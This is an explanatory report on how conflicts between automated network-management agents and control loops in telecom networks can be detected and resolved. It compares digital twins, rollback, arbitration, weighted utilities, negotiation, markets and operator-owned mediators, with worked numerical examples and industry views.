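Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, tested a way to detect when a twin's predictions drift from actual results. In their simulation, one application tries to lower a cell's transmit power to save energy and another tries to raise it to improve service. The twin predicts the results of various compromises, and the controller applies the one with the best prediction. The controller then compares the prediction with the actual result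 and keeps a running average of the error. If the average gets too high, the controller stops using the twin and returns to the setting that has worked best so far.

The researchers measured regret, the gap between the result and the best possible one. With a normal twin, the controller's regret was 0.017 on a normalised scale, against 0.159 for a method that always relied on the twin. When the twin had a severe error of 10 decibels, checking it reduced regret from 11.19 to 0.55 on a different scale. The controller's method assumes that the best setting stays roughly the same over time. If a stadium fills up just as the twin fails, the setting that worked best an hour ago may be a poor choice.

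A twin also requires more disclosure than any other check. To simulate A's request properly, an operator may need to know when A's traffic peaks and how it reacts to delay. The operator can run the twin and tell A only whether the change is safe, but A then has to trust the operator's answer.

If a service crosses two companies' networks, each company could simulate its own part and share only the delay it expects to add. If the limit were 20 milliseconds, forecasts of 9 and 13 milliseconds would put the total over it, and the companies could see this without revealing their networks' layouts. They would still miss effects between the networks, such as one company's rerouted traffic congesting the other's links.

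### Measuring effects and rolling back

Advance checks will miss some conflicts, so the operator also has to compare the network before and after a change. If the result is bad, the operator can restore the last configuration known to work and alert a person.

The operator first has to work out what caused the problem. A rise in delay after A's agent acts may come from that action, another agent's action or heavy evening traffic. The operator needs a record of who changed which setting and when, which measurements each setting affects, and which measurement missed its target. One method in the survey combines the timing of changes with comparisons against equipment that didn't change. If it can't separate the possible causes, it reports shared responsibility. When the agents belong to different companies, that result could leave the companies arguing about who pays.

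The operator must also avoid overreacting, because some problems disappear on their own. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) examines when to step in after a detector reports a conflict. In its example, one application requests 1 decibel more power and another requests 1 decibel less, so the predicted signal stays the same. The signal must not fall below −95 dBm (a less negative number means a stronger signal), and past predictions were usually accurate to within 3.36 decibels.

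| Current signal | Likely range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | −93.36 to −86.64 | Allow both changes, because the whole range is acceptable |
| −95 dBm | −98.36 to −91.64 | Hold back the power cut and wait for another measurement |
| −102 dBm | −105.36 to −98.64 | Step in, because the whole range is too weak |

In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 devices, this method reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. Its safety guarantee holds only if future prediction errors resemble past ones, and a new application or an unusual event could make them differ.

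Undoing a change can be harder than detecting its effects. Other agents may have adapted to the change, so reversing it could create another conflict. Agents also can't restore the old configuration unless it still exists, and some effects, such as a missed trade, are permanent. Janz and colleagues add that relying on checks after the fact gives a mistaken or malicious change longer to do damage, so they prefer to test changes beforehand if there is time.

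A language model is too slow for the fastest corrections. In one system from the survey, a model took about 9 seconds to turn an intent into a network policy, while the controller processed a radio command in 0.7 milliseconds. So ordinary software would have to perform urgent rollbacks, and the model could help investigate afterwards.

Wadud and colleagues found no study that noticed the harm from an implicit conflict, found its cause, fixed it and confirmed that the network had recovered, all on a physical testbed. They also found no shared benchmark for comparing detectors.

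### When correct control loops collide

Janz and colleagues give an example that most of these checks could miss. An operator is enlarging a live slice that needs a very short delay. Three control loops, programs that repeatedly measure and adjust the network, respond at different speeds:

- The radio loop moves capacity to the growing slice from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second.
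- Admission control immediately starts accepting sessions up to the growing slice's new, larger quota.
- The transport loop, which manages the links behind the radio, takes seconds to minutes to choose new paths and change how much priority each slice's traffic gets.

A fourth program directs the change. All four work correctly, but until the transport loop catches up, the neighbouring slice misses its delay limit.

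The draft gives no figures, so suppose that the neighbouring slice has a limit of 20 milliseconds:

| Time | What has happened | Radio delay | Transport delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 8 ms | 8 ms | 16 ms |
| 0.5 seconds | The neighbour has lost radio capacity | 11 ms | 8 ms | 19 ms |
| 5 seconds | Extra sessions are crowding the shared links | 11 ms | 12 ms | 23 ms |
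| 60 seconds | The new transport priorities are in force | 11 ms | 7 ms | 18 ms |

The network violates the limit only during the change. A program that compared the requests wouldn't detect the violation, because each request is acceptable and the final shares fit within the cell. Locks on individual settings wouldn't prevent it either, since each loop changes a different setting.

A digital twin would catch the problem only if it simulated the transition with each loop running at its real speed. A twin that calculated only the final state would report 18 milliseconds and approve the change. Measurement would reveal the breach only after users had experienced it. Giving the neighbour back its radio capacity would then reduce the total delay to 20 milliseconds, leaving no margin, and the operator couldn't remove the extra sessions without cutting people off.

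The breach would not happen if the transport loop acted first, then the radio loop, and admission control raised the quota last. But the growing slice would have to wait about a minute for its extra capacity, and someone would have to know beforehand that the order mattered.

Loops that keep reacting to each other can do more lasting harm. Wadud and colleagues cite a sandbox study of two applications, one meant to maximise throughput and the other to save energy. Together they halved throughput once their decisions began to oscillate.

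If a different company owned the transport links, the radio operator might not know when the new priorities take effect. That company could send a message once they do, without revealing its paths or its other customers, and the radio operator could keep the old quota until the message arrives.

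## Deciding who or what resolves a conflict

When a check finds a conflict between agents inside one company, whoever manages the agents decides which request takes priority. Between companies, nobody has that role by default, so a method settles a dispute only if both sides have agreed to accept the result or one side controls the disputed resource.

In their conflict draft, Janz and colleagues list ten families of methods and suggest which suit each kind of conflict. The last column of this table adds the main difficulty when the agents have different owners.

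| Conflict | Suggested methods | Difficulty between owners |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | Refuse or renegotiate the request, or apply a ranking | Each owner ranks its own request first |
| Soft contradiction over goals | Weighted utilities, negotiation or argumentation | The owners share no scale for comparing goals |
| Soft contradiction over capacity | Markets, fixed shares, priority queues or constraint optimisation | Agents can gain by misreporting their needs |
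| Ordering conflict | Check plans in advance, then put the actions in sequence | Whoever owns the shared item controls the queue |
| Conflict of effect | Digital twin, joint analysis or a check afterwards | The analysis needs data that neither side wants to share |
| Clash with an unstated rule | Standing rules, argumentation, or restating the rule as an intent | The rule's owner may not want to disclose it |

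### Ranking the requests

In arbitration by priority, a coordinator serves the highest-ranked request first and then offers whatever is left to the next one. Suppose the operator sells capacity to the two firms at cost. Each firm gains more from 60 units than from 40, so whichever ranks higher takes 60.

| Ranking | A's gain | B's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | $70 | $40 | $110 |
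| B first | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Alternating every hour | $60 | $45 | $105 |

The coordinator needs only the ranking, so neither firm has to reveal what the capacity is worth to it. The result is quick to compute and easy to check. But the ranking doesn't reflect how much each firm gains. If B ranked first and 60 units were worth only $101 to it, B would still take them to gain an extra $1, and A would lose $20.

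Janz and colleagues consider arbitration dependable when a conflict is visible in advance and someone can defend the ranking, but they don't expect it to scale to many agents with conflicting preferences. Most people would accept that an ambulance service ranks above a video stream, but there is no similar reason to rank A above B. If the firms label their own requests, both will choose the highest priority. Alternating between A and B avoids a dispute over ranking and costs only $5 an hour more than always putting A first.

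The coordinator could also give each firm a fixed share of the path. With 50 units each, both firms could buy only the 40-unit block, and the surplus would fall to $90.

### Weighting what each side gains

Weighted utilities take account of how much each side gains. The coordinator gives each possible outcome a score for each firm, multiplies the scores by the firms' weights, and picks the outcome with the highest total. Here each score is the firm's gain at cost:

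| Weights (A : B) | 60 to A, 40 to B | 40 to A, 60 to B | Who gets 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 70 + 40 = 110 | 50 + 50 = 100 | A |
| 1 : 2 | 70 + 80 = 150 | 50 + 100 = 150 | Tie |
| 1 : 3 | 70 + 120 = 190 | 50 + 150 = 200 | B |

If the larger block moves from A to B, A loses $20 and B gains $10, so B wins the block whenever its weight is more than twice A's. The firms' needs are the same in all three rows, so only the weights change who wins.

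The result also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the coordinator scores each firm's satisfaction from 0 for the smaller block to 1 for the larger. With equal weights, the two divisions now tie, because the new scale no longer reflects that the larger block matters more to A. Janz and colleagues warn that it is difficult to put utilities on one scale and that the formula for combining them contains business choices that are easy to overlook.

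An operator would probably base the weights on its own income. In one of the draft's examples, the weights reflect each slice's revenue and the penalties the operator would owe. Suppose the operator has promised each firm 60 units at the same price per unit, and would owe A $5 an hour for a shortfall but B $15. It would save $10 an hour by giving B the larger block, even though A needs it more.

A customer can therefore gain more weight in the operator's decision by negotiating a higher penalty. If each penalty matched what the firm would actually lose, $20 for A and $10 for B when units sell at cost, the operator would choose the best division out of self-interest. But the operator would have to trust each firm's estimate of its loss, and a firm that exaggerated would get both a larger penalty and better treatment in a shortage.

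### Arguing and optimising

Argumentation suits decisions that someone will have to justify. Agents put forward arguments, and software records which argument attacks which. Suppose A's agent argues that it should get the larger block because its forecast shows heavy order traffic. B's agent replies that the forecast is out of date, and A's agent answers that it updated the forecast five minutes ago. If no agent attacks this last argument, it stands and defeats B's objection, so A's original argument stands too.

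The method depends on somebody checking that A renewed its forecast. It can also end in a stalemate. If A argues that it asked first and B argues that it pays for a higher grade of service, the two arguments conflict, and a cautious procedure accepts neither. The firms then need a ranking of arguments to break the tie, which means arguing about priority again.

In distributed constraint optimisation, each agent controls some of the choices, and together they look for the combination with the lowest total cost. Suppose taking the smaller block costs A $20 and B $10 in lost gains, and no combination may exceed 100 units. The agents could proceed like this:

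1. A's agent tells B's agent that A will lose $20 if B takes 60 units and nothing if B takes 40.
2. B's agent adds its own losses. The total is $20 if B takes 60 and $10 if it takes 40.
3. B's agent chooses 40 units and tells A's agent to take 60.

The agents find the best division without a central coordinator, but only if A reveals its loss and B reports its own honestly. If B pretends that the smaller block would cost it $25, giving B the larger block has the lowest total, $20. Agents that share an owner have no reason to lie like this. With separate owners, the procedure needs payments like those in a truthful auction.

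The search can also become slow. Twenty customers with two options each produce more than a million combinations. Good algorithms skip most of them when few customers share each link, but they can skip fewer when many do.

### Rules, votes and learned habits

Standing rules prevent some conflicts by limiting what agents may do. A rule might forbid any agent to cut a customer below its guaranteed minimum, or require approval before an agent changes a router. Rules are easy to enforce inside one management domain, but they bind another company only if it has accepted them in a contract or the law imposes them. They also rarely decide a close contest. For example, a rule that caps each firm at 60 units would permit both requests and still leave the operator 20 units short.

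Voting works best when the agents want the same thing but disagree about the facts. If three monitoring agents each diagnose a fault correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. If all three run the same model, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the vote adds little. In a dispute over capacity, A and B would each vote for themselves, so the operator would break the tie. If each agent had a vote, A could win by registering more agents.

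Learned coordination uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour over many trials based on the results. In one version, engineers train the agents together and then let them act separately. Janz and colleagues value the adaptability of learned coordination but consider its guarantees too weak for it to be the main method where a contract fixes service levels.

Separate owners would also have to agree on which behavior to reward in training. Even if their agents learned a convention from experience, such as A taking 60 units and B taking 40, neither firm would have promised to keep it. B's owner could install a new model that claims 60, and the two agents would then claim more than the network can supply.

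### Four layers instead of one method

Because each method fails somewhere, the conflict draft recommends combining them. A proposed action passes through four layers:

1. Rules remove actions that are unsafe, illegal or outside the agent's authority.
2. A method suited to the conflict chooses among the remaining actions.
3. A digital twin tries out the chosen action and rejects it if the simulation shows harm.
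4. If harm appears after the change, the system returns to the last configuration known to work and calls a person.

The draft applies this to its example of a live slice growing at a neighbour's expense. Rules would limit the neighbour's delay and each slice's radio capacity. A weighted-utility calculation would then select one plan for both changing the slice and admitting new sessions. The twin would test that plan, and rollback would handle any problems the test did not reveal.

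The rules need to be applied before the utility calculation because the operator sets the weights in that calculation. Suppose enlarging the slice immediately would earn the operator $50 but cause a minute of excessive delay for the neighbour, for which the operator would pay $5 in penalties. An operator that considered only utility would break the neighbour's contract. A fixed delay limit would rule that plan out, provided the limit also applies while the slice is being enlarged.

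Janz and colleagues argue that no single layer is enough. A decision method that nobody tests will miss conflicts that appear only in operation, and a twin without rules has too many options to explore. Relying mainly on rollback leaves customers to discover the problems. Janz and colleagues find the same structure in two ETSI documents and in the market design by Lovén and colleagues, with different decision methods in the second layer.

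The layers can also conflict with each other, which the draft leaves as an open problem. If the utility calculation keeps choosing a plan that the twin rejects, the system needs a rule for when to stop. The twin could return the reason for each rejection, and after three attempts the system could keep the current settings and alert an engineer.

Between companies, the last layer is the weakest. The operator can restore its own settings, but it can't restart a job that A cancelled because of the change. A's engineer and the operator's engineer can each stop only their own company's agents. Even inside one company, the procedure for calling in a person needs improvement. NGMN Alliance finds that current frameworks give too little guidance on how engineers should receive such calls and override an agent's decision.

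### Where to put the agent

Who resolves a conflict also depends on where an agent sits relative to a management domain. The conflict draft describes five placements:

| Placement | How it works | The draft's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Above the domain | The agent sends requests down to the domain, which carries them out | The domain needs a way to report conflicts back up |
| Beside the domain | The agent and the domain can both change the same equipment | Hardest to coordinate, and usually temporary |
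| Inside the domain | The agent is one of the domain's own services | Recommended default |
| Across domains | Agents coordinate between several domains | The natural place for markets and negotiation between domains |
| In layers | An agent for the whole service works above the separate domains | Conflicts pass both up and down |

A real network could mix these. For instance, an operator could put an agent inside each of its domains and another above them all.

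Janz and colleagues prefer to put the agent inside the domain because the domain already has the network's state information and enforces its policies. An agent beside the domain creates a second source of commands, so one source might open a link while the other closes it, and someone would have to decide which to obey. An agent inside has to use the domain's existing procedures for ranking and sequencing changes.

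They also want the IETF to follow ETSI, which they say has already committed to this placement. The document they cite, ETSI's *Study on the Utilization of Agents in Autonomous Networks* (2026), is a group report that represents the views of only the members who took part, so the commitment may be weaker than they suggest.

This placement settles disputes between an operator's agent and the operator's own network, but not disputes with customers. If A's agent stays in A's systems, its requests still cross a boundary between owners. If it moves into the operator's domain, the operator can probably read its instructions and can certainly switch it off, so the seller would decide the outcome instead of negotiating it with A. The draft acknowledges that agents in different domains would still need an interface for resolving conflicts.

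### Six recommendations and a revised draft

The conflict draft ends with six recommendations for another Internet-Draft, *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), which describes an AI agent for managing networks. They come from a Chinese research institute, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and ZTE. They revised their draft on 6 July, less than four weeks after the recommendations appeared.

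| Recommendation | What the July revision does |
|---|---|
| Name all five kinds of conflict, including those between two agents | Describes two problems, both between an agent and a network controller |
| Use the interface between agents to detect and resolve conflicts and to report them back | Lists negotiation and commitment as possible uses, but defines no protocol |
| Put the agent inside the domain by default | Allows it inside or outside the controller |
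| Treat conflicts within a domain, between domains and at a domain's boundary separately | Separates communication within a layer from communication between layers |
| Start with arbitration, weighted utilities, negotiation and standing rules | Specifies no set of methods |
| Describe the controller as a management domain | Says "network controller" |

The February version by Zhao and colleagues used the narrower term "SDN controller", meaning software that controls a network centrally. The revision is therefore slightly closer to the last recommendation, though it gives no reason for the change.

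Zhao and colleagues recommend an agent separate from the controller for networks with several domains and vendors, and an integrated one for networks with a single vendor. If the agent is separate, they advise letting it decide what to do while the controller checks policy and enforces the result, which gives the controller a veto. The networks most likely to have conflicts would therefore often use this arrangement, which the conflict draft advises against as a default.

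Their revision also keeps people more closely involved than the negotiation draft does. In its example, the agent presents a plan and its risks, then waits for the user's approval before asking the controller to carry it out. The revision also requires manual confirmation for changes that put the network at significant risk, as well as rollback and a cut-off that hands a failing task to a person.

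None of this is close to a standard. The conflict draft had ten minutes on the July agenda of NMRG, a research group that works alongside the IETF. Janz and colleagues ended their slides by asking whether interfaces between agents need anything specific to coordination.

### The operator's policy as the final authority

Most of the industry would let the operator make the final decision. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, representatives of Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung all take this view. Nokia's Oguz Sunay wants agents to have permission for specific actions, with a governance layer to stop local automation from overriding the wider goals of a service. Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa argues that an operator should own an AI system's reasoning and action loop, memory and safeguards, but doesn't need to own every part of the system.

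All three companies sell equipment and software to operators, so promising these customers control is good business. They also have reason to limit the influence of the large cloud companies, which are their partners and potential rivals. Ericsson also has a product to sell in this area, and its *Networks that reason and act* describes a coordinating agent that uses utilities to resolve conflicts between optimisation programs, within limits the operator sets.

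The NGMN Alliance, which represents network operators, wants operator-defined policies to guide every resolution. Agents could settle minor conflicts among themselves, while conflicts that are risky or cross several domains would go to a higher agent or an agreed governance process. Agents owned by two separate companies have no higher agent in common, so the companies would need an agreed process, such as arbitration under their contract.

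A panel with speakers from the operator Boost Mobile and the software company Rakuten Symphony took a stricter position. According to Rakuten Symphony's *AI Agents of Chaos* (2026), no two agents should have equal weight, and a conflict between agents is a problem with their requirements. This makes sense for an operator that carries emergency calls, because it can decide that call quality always outranks saving money. But A and B could state their requirements perfectly and still want 120 units from a path that has 100. Giving them unequal weights would end the dispute, but it wouldn't make the result fair.

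The party with control isn't necessarily the one that pays for mistakes. Nokia and Ericsson told Fierce Network that liability for an outage would depend on the contract, the agent's authority, the law and the facts of the incident. A customer that accepts the operator's authority to resolve conflicts should therefore ask for liability terms at the same time.

### Shared governance and markets

In his interview with Saunders, Joe Cumello of Blue Planet rejects one central AI and proposes shared governance, with a network of agents working under common frameworks for decisions and oversight. The frameworks would record which agents exist, what authority each has and when someone should overrule it. Blue Planet sells inventory and network automation software, which such frameworks would need.

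Cumello expects companies to build proprietary systems first, then open them up when their agents have to work with other firms' agents. He also names the hardest questions, including who is responsible when one agent harms another and who judges whether an outcome was correct. Common records would help A and the operator agree on what happened, but someone would still have to decide what the operator owes.

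Janz and colleagues favour markets and negotiation between domains, with central control inside each one. They reason that much of the overhead of coordination comes from moving information between agents, so decisions should be made close to where the information is held. A market also suits owners that keep their values private and have no authority they both trust, but it is a poor way to settle disputes over goals, such as whether emergency traffic should ever give way to paying customers' traffic.

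Two of the draft's four authors work for Huawei, which sells network equipment and would benefit from standards that suit its products. A third, Lauri Lovén, is an academic whose research on markets supports part of the argument. Operators with scarce capacity would also gain from a market, especially if they run it themselves. The draft warns that monitoring doesn't remove an operator's incentive to cheat, and calls for binding commitments, separate administration or competition.

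### A mediator that belongs to one side

The Copenhagen project that offered business customers alternatives to their requests comes closest to a neutral mediator. According to TM Forum, the project's conflict manager sits between the agents and the network. Each agent registers what it may change and which services it could affect. When an agent proposes an action, the manager checks it against existing commitments and policies, then approves it, rejects it, delays it or requests a different version. Rejections include a reason, so the agent can revise and resubmit its proposal.

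For example, an energy-saving agent might propose switching off capacity in ten cells. If one of them serves a factory with a guaranteed maximum delay, the manager can reject the plan and identify the guarantee it would break. The agent can then resubmit the plan for the other nine cells, or for a quieter time.

TM Forum calls this a "single neutral interface", and it may well treat agents from different vendors alike. The demonstration used Ericsson's software for managing services and Amazon's for talking to customers. But equal treatment of vendors does not make the interface neutral between the operator and A, because the operator's policies decide which commitment comes first. Graeme White of the operator Telstra praises the interface as the missing step that would let operators switch on their automation safely.

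The manager also needs to know each intent's priority and the range of compromises its owner would accept. That is reasonable for an energy-saving program, but A's agent would have to reveal its limits to the seller.

A might still accept such a mediator because it has no alternative. Suppose the operator's mediator prices 60 units at $129. A gains $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it accepts. If a rival offered the same units for $105, A would reject any mediator that it expected to set a higher price. A customer's acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a mediator is fair unless the customer could have bought elsewhere.

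The operator would object to a mediator owned by A for the same reason, and it could refuse more easily because A is only one of its customers. Either side might accept the other's mediator for narrow tasks whose results it can check, such as confirming that two requests add up to more than 100 units. For decisions about price or priority, A would want to see the rules and weights in advance, keep its limits hidden, and be able to appeal to someone outside the operator.

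An independent company would be easier to trust, but if the operator chooses the mediator and sends it a thousand disputes a year, while A appears in only one, the mediator has a financial reason to please the operator. The two sides could instead choose the mediator jointly and split the fee. The operator would still control the path, so a deposit or an enforceable contract would need to back the mediator's decision.

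Independence can also weaken as companies come to depend on the mediator's technology. Daws (2026), in *AI agent libraries risk becoming telecom's new OSS trap*, attributes the risk of lock-in to the "bus" that connects agents, not to the AI model. Sunay similarly warned Fierce Network that whoever controls the agents' shared context could have more influence over a network than the company hosting its main software. A mediator that runs on one vendor's platform could therefore become hard to replace, even if nobody intended to give that vendor authority.

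Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* reports plans for a certificate covering the governance of AI, including interactions between agents. The certificate could assure A that an operator follows recognised procedures, but it wouldn't determine who gets the 60 units.

### Evidence from live networks

Operators have used ranking and fixed rules the longest, to coordinate automatic functions inside their own networks. There is much less evidence for the newer proposals. Janz and colleagues report no trial of their four layers. The Copenhagen project was a demonstration, and its team estimates that automation could cut operating costs by more than 30% once conflict management makes it safe to use. TM Forum does not report how many conflicts the manager caught or how many harmless actions it blocked.

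Ericsson mentions early deployments in which agents significantly shortened repair times, and sees potential to resolve up to 70% of routine incidents automatically. Both claims are about finding and fixing faults, so they don't show how well its coordinating agent settles disputes, even between programs that serve the same operator.

Lam (2026), in *Operators must prepare end-to-end service orchestration for agentic AI*, found that most operators using agents to automate a service from end to end have not moved past pilots and trials. The panel reported by Rakuten Symphony expected operators to let agents act alone only where a proven procedure exists, such as removing a faulty node that meets clear criteria. For changes to routing or customer databases, agents would recommend a change and a person would decide.

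None of these sources reports a live network in which agents from two companies submitted a dispute to a mediator and both companies accepted the result.
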